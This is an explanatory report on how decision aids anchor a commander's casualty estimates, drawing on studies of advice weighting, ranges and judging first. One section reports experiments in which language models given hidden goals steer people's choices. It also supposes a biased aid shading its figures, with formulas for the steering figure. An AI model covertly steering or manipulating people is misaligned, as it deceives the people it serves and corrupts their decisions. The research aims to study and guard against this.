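In the threshold model, the commander takes the aid's figure at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case where the listener knows what the adviser wants and allows for it. In their model, an informed adviser sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the adviser in effect reveals only which range the true value falls in.

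Suppose, for example, that casualties are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2,000. The adviser knows the true number and wants the commander's estimate to be 200 below it. If the commander believed exact figures, the adviser would always report 200 too few. Knowing this, the commander would add 200 back, so the adviser would subtract more, and exact figures would become uninformative.

The adviser can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for losses under 1,400 and "high" for losses above that. The commander then estimates losses at the middle of the reported range, which is 700 for "low" and 1,700 for "high". An adviser who knows the true number is 1,400 would like the commander to estimate 1,200, which is equally far from 700 and 1,700, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either message. The adviser prefers "low" when losses are below 1,400 and "high" when they are above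 it, so the commander can believe both messages.

The adviser gains nothing on average, because the commander's estimates are correct on average, but the commander loses detail. At a true value of 1,200, the commander hears "low", estimates 700 and approves an attack that should not have met the limit. No message would carry any information if the adviser wanted the estimate to be 500 or more below the truth, or cared only about getting the attack approved. According to *Cheap Talk*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on messages that have no direct consequences for the sender, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, but listeners learn nothing useful when interests are directly opposed.

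People behave only partly as this theory predicts. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, experiments confirm that less information gets through as the interests of senders and listeners diverge. But senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, because they just add an amount to the true value. Listeners who work out that amount can subtract it.

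### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Working out the amount is difficult in practice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of coins in six jars, worth $18.16 on average. Some students acted as advisers and examined each jar closely. The others, the estimators, read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators paired with some of the latter advisers saw a note in large print under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

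Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results and describes a second experiment. In it, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, whose average price was about $190,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers handwrote the disclosure.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
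|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Houses: advice | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: final estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |

People who knew about the house advisers' incentive discounted the advice more, but the advisers also exaggerated more. When the incentive was disclosed, advice was about $51,000 higher than in the group whose advisers were paid for accuracy, and final estimates were about $26,000 higher, so about half of the exaggeration carried over into the estimates. Estimates were higher when the incentive was disclosed than when it was not, though this difference could be due to chance in both experiments. However, estimators who knew about the incentive earned over a third less per house than those who did not.

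In the coin study, students generally guessed too low, so the most inflated advice brought the average estimate to within two cents of the true average. Individual estimates were still less accurate with disclosure because they varied more. They missed by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 without disclosure.

Cain attributes the greater exaggeration partly to strategy, since advisers expected to be discounted, and partly to a feeling that misleading a warned listener was acceptable. Software with a fixed bias would not exaggerate more for either reason. If advisers had given the same advice about the houses with disclosure as without it, and half of the exaggeration had carried over into the estimates, the estimates would have risen by about $16,000, slightly less than the $17,400 without disclosure. Telling a commander about an aid's bias may therefore help, but less than one might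 hope. A developer who expected the commander to be warned could also increase the bias.

The dissertation also describes an unpublished study that connects this problem to anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting answers that were 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up or down, and others read that the suggestions were random. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

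More recent work does not settle whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. A commander would rarely have such clear evidence about a decision aid. More often, the staff would know only that the developer also sells the weapon the aid recommends.

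### Weights measured in a study of strategic advice

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, combine a model of an adviser steering toward a target with measurements of the weight people give advice. For an adviser with no competitor, their formula works out to

advice = target + ((1 − w) / w) × (target − listener's own estimate)

If the target is 1,000, the commander's own estimate is 1,400 and the weight is 0.5, the advice is 1,000 − 400, or 600, which is the cut-off from the threshold model.

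In the experiment, 69 participants in a university course played city managers who forecast things like the number of applications for a grant. They made a forecast, saw advice, then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Across all the answers, the best-fitting weights were 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the other two sources.

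Averaging each person's weight of advice gives lower figures: 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The higher weights come from a method that counts cases more heavily when the advice is far from the person's own forecast. For the commander who starts at 1,400, the cut-off is about 785 casualties with a weight of 0.65 and about 347 with a weight of 0.38. Both methods are reasonable ways to summarize the same answers, but a figure of 500 would change the commander's decision only with the higher weight.

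The cut-off is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79, which corresponds to cut-offs from about 448 to 894. Someone trying to steer a commander would face the same uncertainty and also have to guess the commander's own estimate. If they planned for a weight of 0.5 and reported 590, but the true weight was 0.38, the commander would settle on about 1,092 and still reject the attack.

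The final part of the experiment tested steering for a good purpose. The city's system gave a figure that was wrong by the same amount as the personal assistant's but in the opposite direction, so the two averaged to the correct answer. Participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the system did not compensate. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though the researchers knew both the correct answer and the assistant's advice. The errors did not cancel out because participants still used their own first forecasts. When people see advice from two AIs, the fitted weight on the city's system is 0.37, so an honest competing estimate of 1,200 would lower the 785 cut-off to about 470.

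### AI systems told to steer people

The studies described so far used figures written by people. Other studies have tested whether current language models can steer a decision through conversation, and found that in some settings they can do so to a considerable degree.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. The share was 26.8 percent when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 percent when the chatbot actively promoted them. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the books reduced the share only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could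 be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, the share was 40.7 percent.

People are easy to influence when they choose a free book, because most have no strong view and little to lose. A commander who has already estimated 1,400 has a view and is responsible for the decision. Still, the gap between 26.8 and 61.2 percent suggests that weights measured with bare numbers may understate the influence of a system that also gives arguments for its figure. A commander who would give a number on a slide a weight of 0.14 might give it more after ten minutes of plausible answers about enemy artillery, though nobody has measured this for casualty estimates.

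*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people rated options before and after talking to an AI. People whose AI had a hidden objective moved toward harmful options. Giving the AI a set of established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm.

The largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), examines what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. It reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. One version of its instructions called for manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. Another gave it a covert goal without requesting such techniques, and prohibited deception. A comparison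 group read one-sided information cards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained manipulative techniques when the instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8 percent when they did not. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. The model's advantage over the cards was greatest for investments, where people divided a sum between two funds, and smallest for supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards on one measure. Results for one subject or country did not reliably predict results for another, so none of these figures can be applied directly to military planning.

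The 8.8 percent is evidence of a limited tendency. The model used manipulative techniques without being asked to, but it did so to pursue a goal the researchers had given it. The study does not show that it would adopt a hidden goal of its own. A developer or an intruder could supply such a goal, and these experiments show that models can then pursue it with some success. It is still conjecture that an aid would acquire a goal in training and shade its casualty estimates to serve it, and the size of the effect on a commander is also conjecture.

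### The sceptical case

There is good reason to think a biased figure would change few decisions. At the tournament forecasters' weight of 0.14, no figure could change the decision of the commander who starts at 1,400. Even at a weight of 0.3, which is higher than the national security professionals gave advice, the aid would have to report fewer than 67 casualties instead of 1,200, and any competent staff would ask why. The evidence of strong influence comes mostly from shoppers and online volunteers, who had less knowledge and less at stake than commanders do.

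This argument is persuasive for a commander who has a firm estimate well away from the limit. It is weaker if the commander gives the aid's figure the pathologists' weight of 0.44, which would put the cut-off at about 491, and it fails if the commander has no independent estimate. It also depends on the commander counting the figure only once. If three staff sections repeat it and the commander moves 14 percent of the remaining distance each time, the aid's figure ends up with a weight of 36 percent, and a projection below about 300 would be enough.

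Giving the aid's estimate a low weight protects a commander from manipulation, but it also blocks honest warnings. Suppose another commander expects 900 casualties and an honest aid projects 1,200. At a weight of 0.14 the final estimate is 942 and the attack goes ahead, while at 0.5 it is 1,050 and the attack is called off. If the aid is more accurate than the commander, the low weight has led to an attack despite a correct warning.

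## Giving a range or distribution instead of a single number

To try to reduce anchoring, a headquarters can ask for the spread of a program's results instead of one figure. In experiments, adding a range to a central figure has more often increased people's use of that figure than reduced it, even though a commander who sees that casualties could fall anywhere from 400 to 2,500 has less reason to stay close to an estimate of 800.

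### One forecast in four displays

Suppose a program simulates an attack 10,000 times. The median result is 800 casualties, the mean is 1,100 and the 90th percentile is 2,500.

| Casualties | Share of runs | Average in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 400 | 10% | 300 |
| 400–800 | 40% | 600 |
| 800–1,200 | 30% | 1,000 |
| 1,200–2,000 | 4% | 1,500 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 6% | 2,250 |
| Over 2,500 | 10% | 3,350 |

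The results form two clusters. In the 16 percent of runs with more than 2,000 casualties, an enemy reserve arrives in time to join the battle. The staff could brief this forecast in four ways.

| Display | What the commander sees | Useful for | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 800 | Comparing the typical results of several plans | The chance of much heavier losses |
| Interval | 80% chance of 400 to 2,500 | Judging whether to prepare for a bad result | Which values in the range are likelier |
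| Percentiles | 10th: 400; 25th: 550; 50th: 800; 75th: 1,130; 90th: 2,500 | Sizing a hospital for a chosen level of risk | The two clusters |
| Full distribution | A chart of all the runs | Finding out what makes the bad runs bad | Errors that every run shares |

Even a single-number estimate requires choosing which number to report, and the right choice depends on how it will be used. To plan replacements for ten attacks like this one, the staff should use the mean of about 1,100 casualties per attack, which gives an expected total of about 11,000. Using the median of 800 would give only 8,000 and leave the units about 3,000 replacements short. A medical planner needs a higher figure than either, because a hospital sized for the mean would be too small in more than a quarter of the runs.

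Now suppose the commander will cancel the attack if the chance of more than 2,000 casualties exceeds 15 percent. The interval shows only that this chance is at least 10 percent, and the percentiles place it between 10 and 25. The full distribution gives 16 percent, so the commander cancels. The distribution also gives the staff a reason to ask what separates the two clusters. Once they identify the enemy reserve as the cause, they can look for a way to delay it, which might make the attack acceptable.

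### How a range can itself anchor

The midpoint of 400 to 2,500 is 1,450, which almost never occurs in the simulation. A commander who assumes that the middle of a range is the most likely value may still start from 1,450. If the commander's own estimate is 600, moving halfway to the midpoint gives 1,025, while moving halfway to the median of 800 gives 700.

Charts of intervals encourage this assumption. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, showed 440 people in the United States a set of climate forecasts, either as a shaded interval or as separate lines, and asked which of several shapes matched the set. Intervals made people more likely to see a bell curve where there was none. When the forecasts were spread evenly, people who saw 22 separate lines were 64 percentage points more likely to recognise this than people who saw a pair of nested intervals.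 Nine lines showed even and two-humped spreads less clearly than 22 did, so a staff that plots only a few runs could obscure the second cluster.

Drawing a line through the middle of a range gives readers a single number again. In *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study* (Mulder, Williams and colleagues, 2023), 65 students used forecasts of ice thickness to choose between a cheap ship and an icebreaking one. When the chart had a median line, they looked closer to the median, even when estimating the maximum thickness. They also misread the upper end of box plots, possibly because they barely looked at the key. In an earlier study with the same charts, non-experts placed the maximum below the top of the whisker, although the key defined the top as only the 90th percentile. A commander who made the same mistake would treat a 90th-percentile estimate of 2,500 casualties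 as beyond the worst case, although one run in ten exceeds it.

The ends of a range can anchor judgments too. Mulder and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional weather forecasters predicted stronger winds after seeing a model's maximum possible wind speeds than after seeing its median speeds. A slide showing "up to 2,500 casualties" could raise a commander's estimate in the same way.

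Negotiators use this effect deliberately. A seller who wants $1,000 can ask for $1,000 to $1,200, which researchers call a bolstering range, or for $900 to $1,100, a bracketing range. Columbia Business School reports that both can draw more accommodating responses, but that a "backdown" range of $800 to $1,000 is unwise. Ames and Mason suggest in *Tandem Anchoring* that ranges work because buyers take both ends as clues to the price the seller would accept, and because an extreme counteroffer feels less polite after a range. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Offering a Range of Numbers Can Lead to an Edge in Negotiations*, the tactic works less well when the range is too wide or unreasonably high, and the most successful ranges usually had ends within 20 percent of each other.

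A staff could also read both ends of a casualty range as clues. Politeness would matter only if the range came from a person, such as a superior. The negotiation results are a reason for caution about a tight range such as 750 to 850, but they provide little evidence about a range of 400 to 2,500, whose upper end is about six times its lower end.

A tight range can also make a sound correction feel extreme. In the last of the seven experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering a larger distance. Staying close to 800 is sensible if the program's results cluster tightly around it. But if someone narrowed the range to make the projection look more certain, the commander will correct it too little.

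### Less pull, better accuracy and better calibration

Studies of ranges often mix three outcomes. The central figure may have less influence, the final estimate may be closer to the truth, or the person's own stated ranges may be better calibrated, so that their 90 percent ranges contain the truth about 90 percent of the time. One outcome can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a commander first estimates 1,600 casualties, the program projects 800, and the actual number is 900. The commander settles on 1,000 without a range and 1,300 with one. The range has reduced the projection's influence but increased the error from 100 to 400.

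*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports six experiments on calibration in which people gave ranges for quantities such as the area of Singapore. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that such ranges are too narrow because people adjust too little in either direction from a best guess. If so, writing the guess down first should not help, and might make the ranges worse. The last two experiments, with 270 participants, asked for 90 percent ranges.

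| Before giving a range, participants | 90% ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Gave and saw no estimate | 34–35% |
| Thought of their own estimate without writing it | 35% |
| Wrote down their own estimate | 40–45% |
| Saw another person's estimate | 31–35% |

Another person's estimate acted as an anchor, correlating at 0.53 with the centre of the range that participants then gave. But it did not reliably worsen their calibration, and it did not change their accuracy. Writing down their own estimate improved participants' calibration but did not reliably improve their accuracy. Block and Harper suggest that the effort showed people how little they knew. Those who wrote an estimate rated their ability at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for people with no estimate and 5.1 for people who had seen someone else's.

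Every group was badly overconfident. People given no estimate typically chose a range whose top was about four times its bottom, which allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction, but the centre of the range was typically wrong by a factor of more than five.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran the largest set of experiments on how strongly an estimate pulls people's judgments, with 17,615 participants in 12 studies. Participants made a prediction, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, with or without a range around it. In 11 of the studies, people used the best guess more when it came with a range, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

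One of these studies used a task unusually close to casualty estimation. In July 2020, 3,622 people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Each then saw one of 16 real forecasts, such as a best guess of 146,000 with a 95 percent range of 140,000 to 158,000. The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the range and 0.52 with it.

That small rise combines two opposite effects. Showing the range lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among people whose own prediction lay inside it, but raised the weight from 0.49 to 0.56 among the three quarters whose prediction lay outside. People may have used the range to check whether their own number was reasonable. The drop is less certain than the rise because it did not appear in most of the other studies. A commander's prediction of 3,000 casualties would lie outside the range of 400 to 2,500. With a central figure of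 800, the higher weight would lower the commander's final estimate from about 1,920 to 1,770.

Participants were right to follow the COVID-19 models more closely, because the models' estimates were more accurate than their own. But ranges also made worthless advice more persuasive. People predicting the number of hits in baseball games chose an adviser's random numbers over their own predictions 31.1 percent of the time without a range and 35.4 percent with one. In another study, 75 and 95 percent ranges increased the use of advice by the same amount. The presence of a range seems to matter more than its contents, so a biased decision aid could make a false figure more persuasive by adding a plausible range.

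Showing a full distribution has not clearly reduced anchoring either. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, had 95 people estimate apartment rents before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw a curve of possible rents, which could be narrow, wide, lopsided or two-humped. People who saw no curve ended up furthest from the model's prediction. The two-humped curve did not make people depart further from the marked prediction, even though it gave that prediction very little probability. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment could not test accuracy, because it treated the model's prediction as the true rent and paid bonuses for being close to it.

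Some people may not understand the display. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band and an explanation that a wider band meant less certainty. They scored lowest on questions about which days had the most and least certain forecasts. Others understand a range but dislike it. In *EUCA* (2021), one person liked being able to compare a price range with their own estimate of a house's value, while another complained of "too much fluctuation". A staff officer who expects the same complaint from a commander has a reason to make the range too narrow.

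### Checking whether a range contains the outcome

A 90 percent range for casualties helps only if about 90 percent of such ranges contain the outcome. If only 60 percent do, and the misses fall equally above and below, a hospital sized for the upper end will be too small in 20 percent of battles instead of 5 percent. The range must also be narrow enough to help with planning, which a range of 0 to 20,000 would not be, even though it would contain almost every outcome.

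Conformal prediction sets ranges from a model's past errors. Suppose the program has made nine earlier projections, and in the worst case actual casualties were 2.5 times the projection. If the next battle is the same kind of case, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. An upper limit of 2.5 times the projection, or 2,000 for a projection of 800, therefore has a 90 percent chance of holding. With only eight past cases, a limit based on the worst error has an 89 percent chance of holding, and the method cannot give any finite 90 percent limit.

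Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, stress that this guarantee is an average and does not apply to the case at hand. Suppose 80 percent of river crossings are lightly defended and the rest are heavily defended. If the ranges contain the outcome in 98 percent of the lightly defended crossings but only 58 percent of the heavily defended ones, the overall figure is 90 percent, which would mislead a commander facing a heavily defended bank. The guarantee also requires past and future cases to be interchangeable, so that their order would make no difference. A new enemy or weapon breaks that condition.

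Ranges that widen for harder cases may be more useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which people were more accurate when a model listed more possible answers in uncertain cases than when its lists had a fixed length and the same coverage. The trial did not involve numerical estimates.

Few headquarters have enough battles to test coverage precisely. If a program's 90 percent ranges are sound, there is only about a 1 percent chance that they will contain six or fewer of ten outcomes, so finding only six within the ranges would be strong evidence against them. Finding nine would be much weaker evidence in their favor, because ranges with a true coverage of 70 percent would contain nine or ten outcomes about 15 percent of the time.

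A staff can collect more cases by forecasting things that happen often, such as vehicle breakdowns or the time a brigade needs to move. Bad results on breakdowns would be a warning about the casualty ranges, though good results would not show that those ranges are sound. The staff can also run the program on past battles, using only what commanders knew beforehand. Fifty battalion forecasts for one attack add less evidence than they seem to, because one unexpected enemy reserve could make them all wrong. The staff has to record every range before the outcome is known.

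### Probabilities in numbers and in words

Staffs often describe a chance of success as "likely" or "a realistic possibility". Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, requires analysts to express and explain their uncertainty. It allows words but ties them to numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Britain's Iraq Inquiry also asked analysts to be explicit about the likelihood of events. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that evaluators applied the directive's standards more consistently after basic training, but they did not test whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate.

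If a commander will attack only with at least a 70 percent chance of success, an estimate that success is "likely" is not enough to decide, because "likely" could mean more or less than 70 percent. "A serious risk of heavy losses" is worse, because "serious" could describe either how probable the losses are or how bad they would be.

Replacing "70 percent" with "likely" leaves the analyst just as uncertain and makes it harder for the reader to see how uncertain the analyst is. The usual objection to numbers, that they suggest precision nobody has, has some merit. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's studies, people rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with a numerical range, and precise anchors may shift judgments more than round ones.

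Verbal forecasts also cause problems when a commander hears from two advisers. Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* cites experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people given two verbal forecasts were more likely than people given two numerical ones to make a judgment more extreme than either forecast. A commander who hears "likely" from both intelligence and operations may conclude "very likely".

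Two forecasts of 70 percent sometimes justify more confidence than either one alone. If the chance of success starts at 50 percent and each section has independent evidence that would raise it to 70 percent on its own, the combined evidence justifies about 84 percent. If both sections read the same report, the answer is still 70. People often fail to consider whether forecasts are independent, even when the forecasts are numerical. But with numbers, a commander who asks about the sources can work out the difference, and the staff can score the forecasts afterwards. Analysts can avoid false precision by rounding and stating what would change the figure, for example "about 70 percent, or 50 if the enemy reserve moves tonight".

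## Independent first judgments and competing estimates

A headquarters can give the commander something to compare with the machine's estimate by having an officer estimate before seeing the machine's figure, asking for reasons why that figure may be wrong, or collecting rival estimates. Presenting the machine's estimate as a range or percentage does not provide that comparison.

### Recording a human estimate first

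The officer first studies the maps, force details and intelligence reports without seeing the machine's figure or anything calculated from it. The officer then writes down an estimate, a range and the main reasons, and nobody may alter that record later. The officer sees the machine's figure and its assumptions only after that, then explains how the two estimates differ and why, and gives a final estimate.

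Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order on trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and the other half contained a deliberate mistake.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
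|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

On these figures, judging first gains 16.2 points when the AI is wrong and loses 1 point when it is right, so it helps overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time. But the confidence interval allows for a loss of roughly 12 points, in which case judging first would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. A headquarters with a very reliable AI therefore has less to gain from judging first than Yan's results suggest.

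Other experiments also found a benefit from judging first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged defendants' guilt with the help of a supposed AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged before seeing its answer were more accurate. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen that is closer to a commander's task because participants gave numerical answers. They estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it first or never saw it. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, calls the evidence for judging first preliminary.

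People who make their own estimate first may cling to it. In the earlier example, the commander estimated 2,000 casualties and the machine 800, and the best combination was 1,040. A commander who gives the machine a weight of only 0.3, as people often do after committing to an estimate, settles on 1,640. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, call a person's own opinion a main obstacle to using other people's well. They asked people to estimate the calories in foods using others' estimates. Some could form their own view first, while others worked "blindfold", without the information needed to form one. Working blindfold made people less self-centred and more accurate.

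These findings conflict less than they seem to. An independent estimate is valuable, but the person who made it may be the wrong one to combine it with the machine's. The engineer could write the estimate and another officer could combine the two, or the staff could set the weights beforehand based on past accuracy. If the commander has to do both jobs, it may help to consider what another well-informed officer would conclude from the same two figures. *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion* (2012) recommends this as a practical way to correct the bias.

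### Looking for reasons the figure may be wrong

Asking people for reasons against a number takes less time than having them make a new estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this method on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years' experience. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel and said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of the experts that a friend considered this figure too low or too high, respectively, and asked them for reasons against it. All of the experts then valued the car.

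| | Heard 2,800 marks | Heard 5,000 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Request for arguments against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The request cut the anchoring effect by two thirds, from 47 to 16 percent of the distance between the anchors. With only 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The friend's opinion is also a problem because it indicated whether the figure was too high or too low. Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the experts had merely felt less need to be polite to the customer. They doubted this because the request also reduced the influence of the low figure, and a higher valuation would not offend a customer. This answers the politeness objection, but the experts could still have treated the friend as a second adviser.

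A follow-up with 31 students left out the friend. The students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that his rival Oskar Lafontaine would be a candidate, after comparing each with 20 or 80 percent. The instructions described these anchors as random. Before estimating, some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and others listed none. The arguments shifted the estimates, but the anchors still had about the same effect in every group.

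Listing arguments therefore shifts estimates without removing the anchor's effect, and the two effects may not cancel out. Students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event ended 0.26 standard deviations below the average answer, while those who saw 20 percent and argued for it ended 0.12 above. Both groups overcorrected, but they were too small to show by how much.

Suppose that asking why casualties could be higher adds 60 to any commander's estimate. If 240 is justified, a commander who would have settled on 170 ends up at 230, which is much closer, but one who had already reached 240 ends up at 300. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort a judgment that was already accurate. A staff could ask why casualties could be higher or lower, then check the reasons against the program's inputs. Someone can verify that "the simulation has no minefield", while "the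 enemy may fight harder than expected" would count against any projection.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate way to challenge a favoured conclusion, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every explanation, rate how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested this method on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

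The method did not help. Analysts who used it gave probabilities that missed the correct values by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the method ignores supporting evidence, so an explanation with four strongly supporting facts and one strongly contrary fact ranks below one with almost no support and a single mildly contrary fact. The experiment shows that a formal procedure for challenging a conclusion can take time without making the answer more accurate, but it does not contradict the car study, because the analysts saw no anchor.

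### Averaging rival estimates

Suppose k estimates are equally accurate, each with an error variance of V, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their sum has k terms of V and k(k − 1) terms of rV. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = V × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average's error is V × 4.2 / 5, or 0.84V. That is only 16 percent lower than the variance for a single estimate, and the typical error is about 8 percent lower. The table shows the standard deviation of the average's error when each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 300 casualties.

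| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 212 | 232 | 285 |
| 3 | 173 | 205 | 279 |
| 5 | 134 | 180 | 275 |
| No limit | 0 | 134 | 268 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging in more models cannot bring the error below 268. Averaging one model's estimate with one officer's would bring it to 232 if the two were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of only 0.2. If the officer is much less accurate, a plain average can be worse than the model's estimate alone. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as leaving out a minefield.

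### How similar AI forecasting errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the probabilities that three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave for 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. By the formula above, three estimates with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

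Some of that correlation comes from chance rather than shared bias. Suppose two models give every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Neither could do better, yet their errors match on every toss because they make the same forecast of the same outcome. World events also involve chance, so even good forecasters make some of the same errors. A staff that averages their estimates will not remove shared errors from either source.

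Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly toward the answers the models later gave. But they also moved toward the true outcomes, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no reliable sign of influence. For every 10 points of difference between the crowd's earlier forecast and the models', the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points toward the models, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

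The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Some of the later forecasts were made as early as February 2023, when few people had used a language model for long, so the result is weak evidence about forecasters who consult one every day. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them.

Human and AI errors can be similar even if neither copies the other. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as the models later did. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, but it gives some reason to doubt that an officer's judgment is fully independent of a model's estimate when both draw on the same reports.

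Showing a commander two models may not reduce reliance on AI either. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants gave the city's system less weight when they also saw a second AI, but the two AIs together had a weight of 0.65, the same as the city's system had alone. If both AIs shared an error, the final forecast would be no better protected against it than with one AI.

### Calling a second officer only when needed

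*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get an independent check without asking several people every time. A human and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides.

Suppose each officer is right 70 percent of the time, the machine is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer in three cases:

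- The first officer and the machine are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first officer is right, the machine is wrong and the second officer is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first officer is wrong, the machine is right and the second officer is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The total is 82.6 percent, compared with 78.4 percent for a majority vote of three officers. The procedure needs an average of 1.38 officers per question, while the vote needs 2.42 even if the third officer votes only to break a tie.

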